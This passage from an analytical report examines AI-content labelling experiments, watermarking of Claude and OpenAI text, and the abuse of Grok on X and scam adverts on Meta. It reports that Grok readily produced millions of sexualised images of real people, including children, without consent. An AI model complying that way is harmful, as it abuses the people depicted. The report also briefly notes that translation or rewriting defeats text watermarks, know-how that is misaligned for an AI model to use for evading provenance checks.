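| Twitter suspensions | A third of suspended users with Gab accounts posted there | Other networks, and people without a Gab account |
| US age-check laws | 47 to 94% of lost searches, depending on the assumed size of the rival site | Smaller sites and VPN use |
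| Chip cards, first two years | At most 46% of the reduction in losses | Later learning by criminals |
| LoJack in Mexico | 18% of prevented thefts | Moves to distant states or other crimes |

The share of users or offenders who moved was generally larger when moving was easier. Changing websites takes seconds, and an established online community can rebuild itself within weeks if its leaders have a new site ready. Fraudsters had to learn new methods, and car thieves had to travel. But this comparison is only rough because the studies measure such different things, and most cover too few destinations to rule out that far more people moved.

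The two LoJack studies fit Kunreuther and Heal's argument that hidden defences displace fewer attacks. LoJack deterred American thieves because they knew it existed, and they could avoid it only by stealing fewer cars in cities where it operated. Mexican thieves could avoid it by choosing a different model or crossing a state border. The comparison is suggestive at best, because policing and the market for stolen cars also differ between the two countries.

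Platforms are usually closer to the Mexican case. Every visitor can see an age check, and anyone can discover most other defences with a test upload. A platform could make its defences harder to discover by checking a random sample of uploads more thoroughly, much as LoJack protected an unknown fraction of cars. That would deter people only if detection had consequences for them. Someone who steals a car with a hidden tracker risks arrest, but someone whose AI video is labelled can delete it and try again from a fake account that costs a few cents.

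## Experiments on viewers who see labels on only some content

Viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI material may assume that an unlabelled video is real, so an AI video that escapes labelling may deceive more people on a platform that labels other AI videos than on one with no labels. If this effect were strong enough, a platform that labels only a few AI items could leave its users more deceived than a platform that labels none. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised this possibility under the name "implied un-manipulated effect". The idea comes from research on fact-checking.

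### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began adding the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to false news stories. Fact-checkers could not review every story, so Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how the notice affected stories without it. In the summer of 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 fabricated headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw the notice on six of the fabricated headlines. Participants rated each headline's accuracy, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

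In a second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the pictures for 12 of the 16 false headlines.

| Headline | Accuracy rating, no warnings used | Accuracy rating, some warnings used | Would share, no warnings used | Would share, some warnings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | 0.220 | 0.187 | 29.8% | 16.1% |
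| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Warnings made people less likely to believe or share the headlines that carried them, and more likely to believe or share headlines without them. Pennycook and colleagues call this increase the implied truth effect and estimate that it was about a third as large as the decrease for headlines with warnings. Both changes were much larger in the second experiment, probably in part because its red stamp was easier to notice.

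The second experiment also included a group who saw "FALSE" stamped on false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. In this group, 26.9 percent would share an unstamped false headline, slightly fewer than with no stamps at all. With both stamps in use, an unstamped headline was clearly one that nobody had checked. Willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, from about 40 percent to 35.

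Pennycook and colleagues calculated that if fact-checkers tag fewer than about a third of false headlines, the warnings will increase belief in false news overall. Based on the second experiment's figures, tagging a fifth of the false headlines would raise average willingness to share them from 29.8 percent to 32.2, while tagging half would lower it to 26.2. The calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size however many headlines have tags. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

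### What a missing label should tell a viewer

If a platform labels some fakes, an unlabelled item really is more likely to be genuine, so part of the effect is sound reasoning. Pennycook and colleagues show this with a model based on Bayes' rule, and a simplified version is enough to find when partial labelling does harm. Suppose a viewer thinks that a share g of images is genuine, and the platform labels a share c of the fakes and none of the genuine images. The chance that an unlabelled image is genuine is then:

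g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − c))

The table applies this formula, assuming half the images are genuine. The last two columns give the viewer's average belief across all the fakes, counting each labelled fake as zero.

| Share of fakes with a label | Belief in an unlabelled image, if the viewer knows the share | Average belief in fakes, if the viewer knows the share | Average belief in fakes, if the viewer assumes every fake has a label |
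|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 57% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% | 20% | 25% |

When viewers know what share of fakes a platform labels, more labelling always reduces their average belief in fakes, even though each unlabelled fake becomes more convincing. Labels do net harm only when viewers overestimate that share. If viewers expect a share g of images to be genuine and believe the platform labels a share c′ of the fakes, labelling raises their average belief in fakes when the true labelled share, c, is less than (1 − g)c′. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' August 2026 sample, a third of the deepfakes had a platform label. On this model, labelling at that rate would mislead people who expected half of such images to be genuine and thought the platform labelled every fake, but it would help people who knew the true rate.

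The relevant figure is the share of deceptive items that carry a label. It can be far lower than the labeled share of all AI items, because people who want to deceive can choose generators that add no marks.

### Labels on AI images

Unlike a fact-check warning, an AI label describes how an image was made, so it can appear on a true story. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*) showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts paired human-made or AI-made images with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels with deliberate errors.

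As intended, the labels slightly reduced belief in false claims with AI images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it did not. But the groups who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, such as a post about an unknown species at Chernobyl that used a real photograph. Belief in true claims with human-made images did not clearly change.

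Participants therefore seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured how well people told true claims from false ones with a standard score:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score for telling true claims from false ones is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that the person cannot tell true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small decline that only just reached statistical significance. The result also depends on the mix of posts, since half of the false claims came with human-made images. Judging claims by whether their images are labeled as AI-generated would work better in a feed where most false claims came with AI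 images.

The extra belief in false claims with human-made images could be an implied truth effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest that labels might draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested partial labelling more directly. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with real news photographs, and asked whether each event had taken place. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Each label lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 0.27 standard deviations). Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations).

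Most of that increase may have been beneficial. Belief rose by 0.024 for the real photographs but by only 0.011 for the unlabelled AI images, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The study was not large enough to establish that the two increases differ. Even if belief in unlabelled AI images rose by the full 0.019, labelling a third of all AI images would reduce average belief in them by about 0.018, and labelling would do net harm only if fewer than about 17 percent had labels. Like the fact-check calculation, these figures assume that the effect doesn't change with the share of images that have labels.

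Other evidence on whether partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found this effect in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, the largest sample among these studies. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, in *It Works When It Works*, found only limited evidence of it in two experiments on political images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study of text headlines in which AI labels did not affect unlabelled items. There is probably an effect for images, but it is small compared with the direct effect of the label.

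### Labels on text

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, whereas the image studies recruited volunteers from online panels. In mid-2024 each person read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range.

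The label also made readers less interested in the policy, but it didn't change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. These results are some evidence that labels don't make people suspicious of everything online. The experiment couldn't test for an implied truth effect, because each person saw only one article.

Labels on text can also backfire. In an experiment reported by The Debrief, more than 400 people judged science posts on social media, and AI labels made false posts more credible and true ones less credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made false claims with AI images less credible, so results from one kind of content may not apply to another.

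### The missing experiment on coverage

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to feeds with labels on different shares of the AI items. Such an experiment would show whether the harm from partial adoption grows or shrinks as more companies adopt labels. Each group might see labels on none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the AI images, and the researchers would compare belief in the unlabelled ones.

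The closest test of partial labeling is the group in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey that saw labels with errors. A third of the AI images in that group had no label, and a third of the human-made images were mistakenly labeled. These participants were worse than those who saw accurate labels at rejecting false claims with AI images, but better at accepting true ones. Their overall ability to tell true from false was about the same. Because the group saw both kinds of labeling error, the result doesn't isolate the effect of missing labels.

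Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on half of the false headlines in their first experiment and three-quarters in their second, and the implied truth effect was larger in the second. That fits the model, in which a missing warning means more when warnings are common. But they also changed the warning's design and the question they asked, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the share of headlines with warnings.

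### Whether viewers correct for the gaps

If partial labelling does harm because people overestimate how much has been checked, a platform could tell them how much has not. Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence on whether this would help. They told participants beforehand that fact-checkers had reviewed 75 percent of the headlines, and that unchecked headlines would look the same as those found to be true. The implied truth effect still appeared, and 38.3 percent of the group who saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that the unstamped headlines had passed a check.

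This was partly justified. Each person in that group saw 16 true headlines and four false ones without a stamp, so an unstamped headline had an 80 percent chance of being true, compared with 50 percent in the group without stamps. Participants who followed the explanation correctly should have become more willing to believe unstamped headlines. Explaining the gaps in labelling can prevent people from trusting unlabelled items too much, but it can't remove the advantage that an unlabelled false item gets from appearing among mostly true ones.

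People also seem to be poor judges of how complete the labelling is. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67.3 percent of the group that saw accurate labels on every AI image said they had noticed AI images without a label, compared with 72 percent of the group where a third of the labels were missing. The question may have encouraged people to say yes, but the gap between the groups is small. Both groups still relied on the labels, so general scepticism about labels did not protect them.

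Labelling genuine material is the only remedy shown to remove the effect in an experiment, and that experiment used headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label on images. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, also favour labelling human-made content. They recorded brain activity in 30 people looking at real and AI-made faces, some labelled accurately and some falsely. Brain responses varied with the label but not with the face's actual origin, so viewers had little basis to notice that a label was wrong. Labels on genuine photographs would therefore need to be accurate, and photographers without a camera or program that signs its files would lose credibility, as the unstamped true headlines did.

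A label may also fail to convince people. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made, and labels did little to correct such mistakes.

### From surveys to real feeds

Survey participants probably pay more attention to labels than people scrolling through a feed, because researchers ask them whether each post is true and show them a label every few posts. Both the direct effect of a label and its effect on unlabelled posts are likely to be smaller in an ordinary feed. Some of the 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups had never heard of AI labels, and a missing label can't reassure someone who doesn't expect one. On the other hand, people may learn to rely on labels over months of use, which a ten-minute survey can't measure.

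*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) came closer to a real feed with a prototype in which creators describe how they used AI and viewers can inspect the record. Fifteen viewers examined nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the records to judge the posts, but approving of a creator's disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust the picture. The study can suggest how people reason, but its sample is too small to estimate the size of an effect.

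Changes in belief don't always change behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people considered more detailed AI labels more transparent, but their engagement with the images stayed the same. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong also found that people learned from labels where political images came from, but their engagement didn't change. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, however, labels made people less willing to share posts, including true ones. In Adena and colleagues' study, people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. That comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised ones, because people who distrust a news outlet may be quicker to suspect its pictures.

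The right measure depends on the harm. A scam video works only if the victim believes it, so belief is the right measure for scams. An inflammatory fake can spread among people who don't care whether it is real, so the number of shares matters more. A label does little for the victim of a fake intimate image, because the image can humiliate them even when every viewer knows AI made it.

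## Two cases of an AI company that differed from its rivals

A label does little for the victim of a fake intimate image, so it matters more that companies set their image generators to refuse such requests. Refusal has the same weakness as the other defences, because someone refused by one generator can try a laxer one. Two events in 2026 give some evidence of how readily people switch. In January, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made millions of sexualised images, many of them of real people who had not consented. In August, Anthropic announced a watermark on all text from its new Claude models, and some customers said they were leaving.

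### Three counts of Grok's images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and at the time also owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could ask that account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result for everyone to see. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking for sexualised versions of photos of women and children. They did not have to defeat any safeguard, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), because Grok complied with simple requests.

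Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They also estimated how many of the images were sexualised, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. AI Forensics had examined an earlier sample.

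| | AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What they looked for | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | Not given | 1.8 million | 3 million |

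Sampling error explains little of the difference between the two totals. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's raw count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images, and a random sample of that size is accurate to within one percentage point. CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is scaled up from only 101 images, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000.

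The definitions matter more. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. Both used AI models to sort the images, though the Times reporters checked some by hand. Neither definition required that the person be real or have refused consent. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, which would have met CCDH's definition. The totals are therefore good evidence of scale but are not counts of victims.

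### Why use of Grok grew so fast

None of the three counts included tests of the same requests on rival image generators, so they do not establish how much stricter the rivals were. If other large generators did refuse such requests, the surge might have come from people who moved to Grok from those tools, or from people who had never used such a tool and started because Grok was readily available to them.

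The timing supports the second explanation. xAI had offered an adult-content mode on Grok's own website since August 2025, so people looking for a permissive generator had had several months to find it. On December 29, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, and two days later Musk's post drew attention to it. The number of images rose fourteenfold. Nothing suggests that rival companies tightened their rules that week.

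The Times reporters note that people who wanted such images could also get them from similar tools elsewhere. But CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the reporters that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok.

The other tools lacked an audience. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts. A user could make an image without leaving the conversation, and the image appeared to the same readers, often including the woman in the photograph. In the three-platform illustration, k was what an attacker lost by having to open new accounts or build a new following after switching platforms. It was close to zero for someone already on X.

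The scale also makes it unlikely that most of this activity had moved to Grok from elsewhere. Grok posted about 4.1 million more images in the second nine days than in the first. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't equivalent, and private apps may have produced far more than any forum displayed, but nobody has identified a source so large that four million images could have moved from it to Grok in nine days.

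The surge still required a more permissive generator, because few of these images would have appeared if X had given the same feature to one that refused to sexualise real people. Most likely, Grok's weak refusals made the abuse possible, and its integration into X greatly increased the scale. Measuring the two effects more precisely would require usage figures from rival generators and nudifying apps for the same weeks.

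### What X changed and what governments did

X first limited image requests to paying users, on January 8 according to Conger and colleagues and on January 9 according to AI Forensics. Verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objected that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it.

In mid-January, X announced a second, broader restriction that would stop everyone from asking Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10 percent. If paying users kept making images at their old rate, the two changes together would have cut the number of such images on X to about 4 percent of its earlier level. The Times reporters found that Grok would still edit images to put women in leotards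 and one-piece bathing suits.

The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app could still undress real people in photographs, and AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images on January 20. Some users may therefore have moved from one xAI product to another. Outsiders can't measure this by counting posts, as they did on X, because images in the app and on the website are private unless the user shares them. A private image does less damage to the victim than a public one, but the user can post it anywhere.

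Governments acted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, and on January 8 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On January 12 the UK regulator Ofcom began its own investigation, while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general followed on January 14. Musk had first responded on January 3, saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X tightened its rules only after the investigations and blocks, which suggests that government pressure worked. But the public outcry was growing at the same time, and the company has not said what led to the change.

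### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic was stricter than some of its rivals, but not all, in watermarking its models' text. It disclosed the watermark in August 2026 and explained it in a post on August 14. The watermark applies to all text from Claude models released after August 2, and users cannot turn it off. Anthropic adopted it to comply with EU law but applied it worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region. OpenAI had built a text watermark and in 2024 explained why it was withholding it. Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024.

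Many objections concerned quality, since the watermark affects which words Claude uses. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) treated this as tampering with the text and complained that the first announcement did not explain the method. Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and cited Google's finding that Gemini users rated watermarked and ordinary answers equally. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care* countered that people who ask an AI to write for them are not the best judges of writing.

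Other customers feared false accusations. Someone who writes a report and asks Claude to proofread it could end up with a mark on their own work. Shah (2026), in *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*, reported that consultants and developers worried about clients' rules. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's word choices for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some users admitted they objected because they did not want clients or teachers to detect AI work they were supposed to have done themselves.

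Users also claimed that the watermark secretly identified them, and made the contradictory claims that anyone could remove it and that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

### How many customers left

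The reports of subscribers leaving trace back to a Business Insider article of August 14. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) says the article drew on dozens of posts on X and interviews with four people who said they had cancelled, some of whom provided confirmations. One had paid for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month. According to Shah, some former subscribers were moving to services that did not mark text in the same way.

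A few people certainly left, but posts on X are weak evidence of how many. Fortune (2026) reported in April that power users were cancelling over the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In August, some people announcing cancellations also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive. Gizmodo wrote that the cancellations might be a blip or less.

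Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations. Its statement is more informative than the posts on X because the company can see every account, but it has a commercial interest in the answer and did not publish the figures. The protest could still have caused some cancellations. If, for example, 10,000 people cancel on an ordinary day and that number usually varies by 500 either way, an extra 200 cancellations a day would not stand out, even though they would far outnumber the dozens of posts.

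The statement also came only days after the announcement, when Anthropic was still describing the watermark as a feature of future models. Customers who disliked the plan could keep using an older Claude model without the mark. They might also stay subscribed but do some of their work elsewhere. The Claude Max subscriber who wrote Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* was looking for another writing tool but did not mind a watermark on code. Cancellation figures would not include such a customer until they gave up the subscription altogether.

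### An independent test of the method

Nemecek and colleagues tested the objection about quality in the same experiment in which they found detection on code to be little better than chance. They ran SynthID's open-source text watermark, on which Anthropic based its own, on two small models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark, using the same random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices. It then answered again without the watermark from a different seed, to show how much two unwatermarked answers differ. The models also attempted 364 coding problems ten times each.

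| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose: change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Prose: change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Prose: judge's preference for the watermarked answer (50% is even) | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Code: programs that passed their tests, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Code: programs that passed their tests, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
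| Prose: chance that a marked text scores above an unmarked one | 78% | 82% |
| Code: chance that a marked program scores above an unmarked one | 55% | 57% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model. The watermark changed it no more than a new seed did, and the judge had no clear preference, so the watermark did not measurably worsen the prose. On code, Gemma's score did not drop and Llama's fell by 3.1 percentage points. Llama's margin of error extended slightly past five points, the limit Nemecek and colleagues had set in advance for calling the two versions equivalent. They describe the loss as at most three points, which is fair for the measured averages but a little too confident as an upper limit.

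The last two rows show how well the detector separated watermarked from unmarked output, where guessing would score 50 percent. The detector did badly on code, partly because 25 to 31 percent of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, and most were short. It did better on prose, but when set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100, it caught only 39 percent of marked passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and 56 to 59 percent of those of 400 tokens.

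On this evidence, developers who cancelled because they expected much worse code were probably mistaken. But the test does not fully resolve 404 Media's complaint, because the judge was an AI model instead of a careful human reader. The test also used English questions and models much less capable than Claude. The mark's greater weakness is that it may not identify code as AI-made.

### Why outsiders cannot test Claude itself

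Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this comparison on Claude, because users cannot turn the watermark off to get matching answers without it. Anthropic also has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark or whether it turns it off where the model has little choice of wording. A company has a reason to do that for code, but outsiders could not then tell how much of its output is unmarked.

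Nemecek and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's detector, but independent researchers can now apply to Anthropic for access. With it, they could measure how often the detector misses Claude's text or flags human writing that Claude has edited, an error rate for which there is little evidence. They still could not measure the watermark's effect on quality unless Anthropic also gave them matching answers.

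Anthropic's claim that its watermark carries no information about the user is the hardest to check. The published method stores none, but a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text by finding which key matched, and the text would look the same to everyone else. Only an auditor with access to the keys could rule this out. Outsiders can check for hidden characters and extra tokens, and their findings so far agree with Anthropic's account.

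Nemecek and colleagues attribute the strong reaction to the lack of checks, since people who cannot test an assurance tend to assume the worst. That is plausible, but Google's text watermark was no easier to check, and the researchers consider the response to Claude's watermark the largest public test so far. The difference in response may be due as much to timing and publicity as to what outsiders could verify.

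### Movement towards the laxer company

Neither case yields a displacement share. Grok's growth makes a stronger impression because outside researchers could measure it, but they did not measure whether any other company lost users. For Claude, the only evidence about losses is Anthropic's statement that it saw no clear rise in cancellations, and the only evidence of gains elsewhere is Shah's report that some former subscribers were moving.

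Users also faced different choices. Grok let people on X do something new with almost no effort, while Claude's customers would have had to give up a tool they used for work to avoid a mark that most of their readers could not check. Unsurprisingly, people made millions of images with Grok in days, and few customers visibly left Claude. Anthropic's experience is somewhat reassuring for a company deciding whether to add a watermark, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that refused a popular kind of request.

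The total number of cancellations also matters more to Anthropic than to the people a watermark is meant to protect. Suppose 1 percent of customers use Claude to deceive others about who wrote a text. If all of them left, Anthropic might barely notice, but the watermark would no longer catch any of them. The users who admitted hiding AI work from clients and teachers belong to this group, and nobody knows how many of them switched to another service.

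Both cases also became news because the reaction was unusually strong. A company that adopts a safeguard and hears no complaints attracts little attention, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often users move. Several things changed at once in the Grok case, including the editing feature, Musk's promotion and the public display of results, so the effect of being laxer than other companies cannot be isolated.

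From November 3, Anthropic extended Claude's watermark to four older models (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle*), and by early December its list of watermarked models went back as far as Claude Opus 3. Six of the older models may still produce unmarked text when developers change certain settings. But most customers could no longer avoid the watermark by choosing an older model, so cancellations in November would be better evidence of their willingness to leave than cancellations in the first days after the August announcement.

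## Why companies adopt or hold back, and what the law requires

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text because EU law requires it. OpenAI started to do the same in October 2026, about three years after its text watermark was first ready. Companies rarely explain such delays, but some of OpenAI's internal surveys and arguments reached the press, as did a much larger set of documents from Meta. They show more about why companies hold back than outside tests can.

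### The text watermark OpenAI withheld

In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had argued for about two years over a watermark for ChatGPT's text. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that the watermark had been ready for about a year and that its detector was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages.

OpenAI surveyed opinion in April 2023 and found that people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69 percent thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted these figures from the Journal and concluded that a watermark would put a company at a disadvantage and would not work, because a determined cheat could switch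 to another model.

The 30 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often overstate how they would react to a change, and those who use a product less may still keep using it. The question also assumed that a rival would offer unmarked text, so the answers are a poor guide to a market where the same law binds every large company.

After the story appeared, OpenAI gave its own reasons for holding back. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing but was "trivial" to defeat by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried about harming people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language, and about errors at scale. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human-written essays, schools that checked 5 million such essays would falsely accuse 5,000 students.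 In a statement quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, OpenAI said it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives.

Those weaknesses remained in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) covers textGrain, OpenAI's new text watermark. At a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of unmarked text by mistake, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, and its success rate fell to 17 percent once a quarter of the words had changed. OpenAI still gives missed watermarks and false positives as its reasons for keeping the detector off the public web.

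OpenAI deployed the watermark despite these problems and made it the default only in the EU. The law is therefore a more likely explanation for the change than better technology. OpenAI's doubts about the technology may still be sincere, since they would also explain why it did no more than the law required.

In the summer of 2023, companies including OpenAI and Google voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop ways for users to recognise AI content, "such as a watermarking system", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. OpenAI built a watermarking system for text but did not release it.

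### Meta's revenue from scam adverts

OpenAI might lose some users by adding a watermark. Other defences reduce a platform's revenue more directly, because they block paying customers. Two Reuters investigations from November and December 2025, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion adverts a day with clear signs of fraud.

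Meta could already identify many of the likely offenders. Its software estimated the probability that each advertiser was committing fraud, but Meta banned only those with a probability of at least 95 percent. It charged suspected scammers below that level more to win an advertising auction. Higher prices should reduce the number of scam adverts, but Meta also earns more from each one that still runs.

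In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with a higher legal risk. The team's limit was therefore less than 4 percent of that income.

Meta also weighed this income against fines. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to a November 2024 document, six months of revenue from the riskier adverts almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document recorded that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Under a plan presented to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg the month before, Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon.

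The strongest evidence comes from China, where Meta's own figures changed when its policy did. In 2024, about 19 percent of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause, after what a document called a follow-up from Zuckerberg, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Scammers might have found ways around the team's methods anyway, but the share rose close to its old level within months of the pause, which suggests that enforcement had been holding it down.

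Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that the 0.15 percent was not a hard limit, that Meta did not have a policy of acting only when forced, and that the China team was always meant to be temporary. He also said that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that tests of the higher auction prices had shown fewer reports and slightly lower revenue.

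Some of this conflicts with the documents, and outsiders can't settle the dispute because Reuters chose what to quote and Meta has not published the rest. Neither side disputes that staff calculated how much revenue enforcement would cost. Scammers had also noticed the difference between companies. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded: "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." This is consistent with a weakest-target problem, although the review did not measure how many scammers had moved.

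These figures help explain how one company can readily adopt some defences and limit others. Meta loses almost no income when it matches known abusive images or marks pictures made by its own image generator, but it loses a customer when it bans an advertiser.

### Who gains from marking

In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) give four reasons companies tend to adopt weak watermarks or none. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation even if nobody can check how well it works. A strong watermark that outsiders can check is riskier or more expensive, because a public detector helps people evade or forge the mark, while a restricted one needs secure keys and a system for granting access. A company that acts alone may lose users to rivals with unmarked output. Finally, rules may not last, as when the Trump administration revoked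 the 2023 executive order that had promoted watermarking.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that a company's incentive to watermark AI output depends on where people use that output. A company that runs both the generator and the platform, as Meta and TikTok do, is likely to welcome watermarks, because it wants to know how people use its tools and its viewers want to know what they are looking at. Businesses that buy AI services may also want watermarks so that they can measure use. But if customers take the output elsewhere, as with essays and social media posts, the AI company has little reason to produce evidence that its tool was used.

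Text watermarks fit this argument fairly well. Google, which also runs a search engine and YouTube, began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, before any EU duty applied. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose customers mostly paste the text somewhere else, began in 2026 in response to the law. But three companies are a small sample, and Google also had the technology first.

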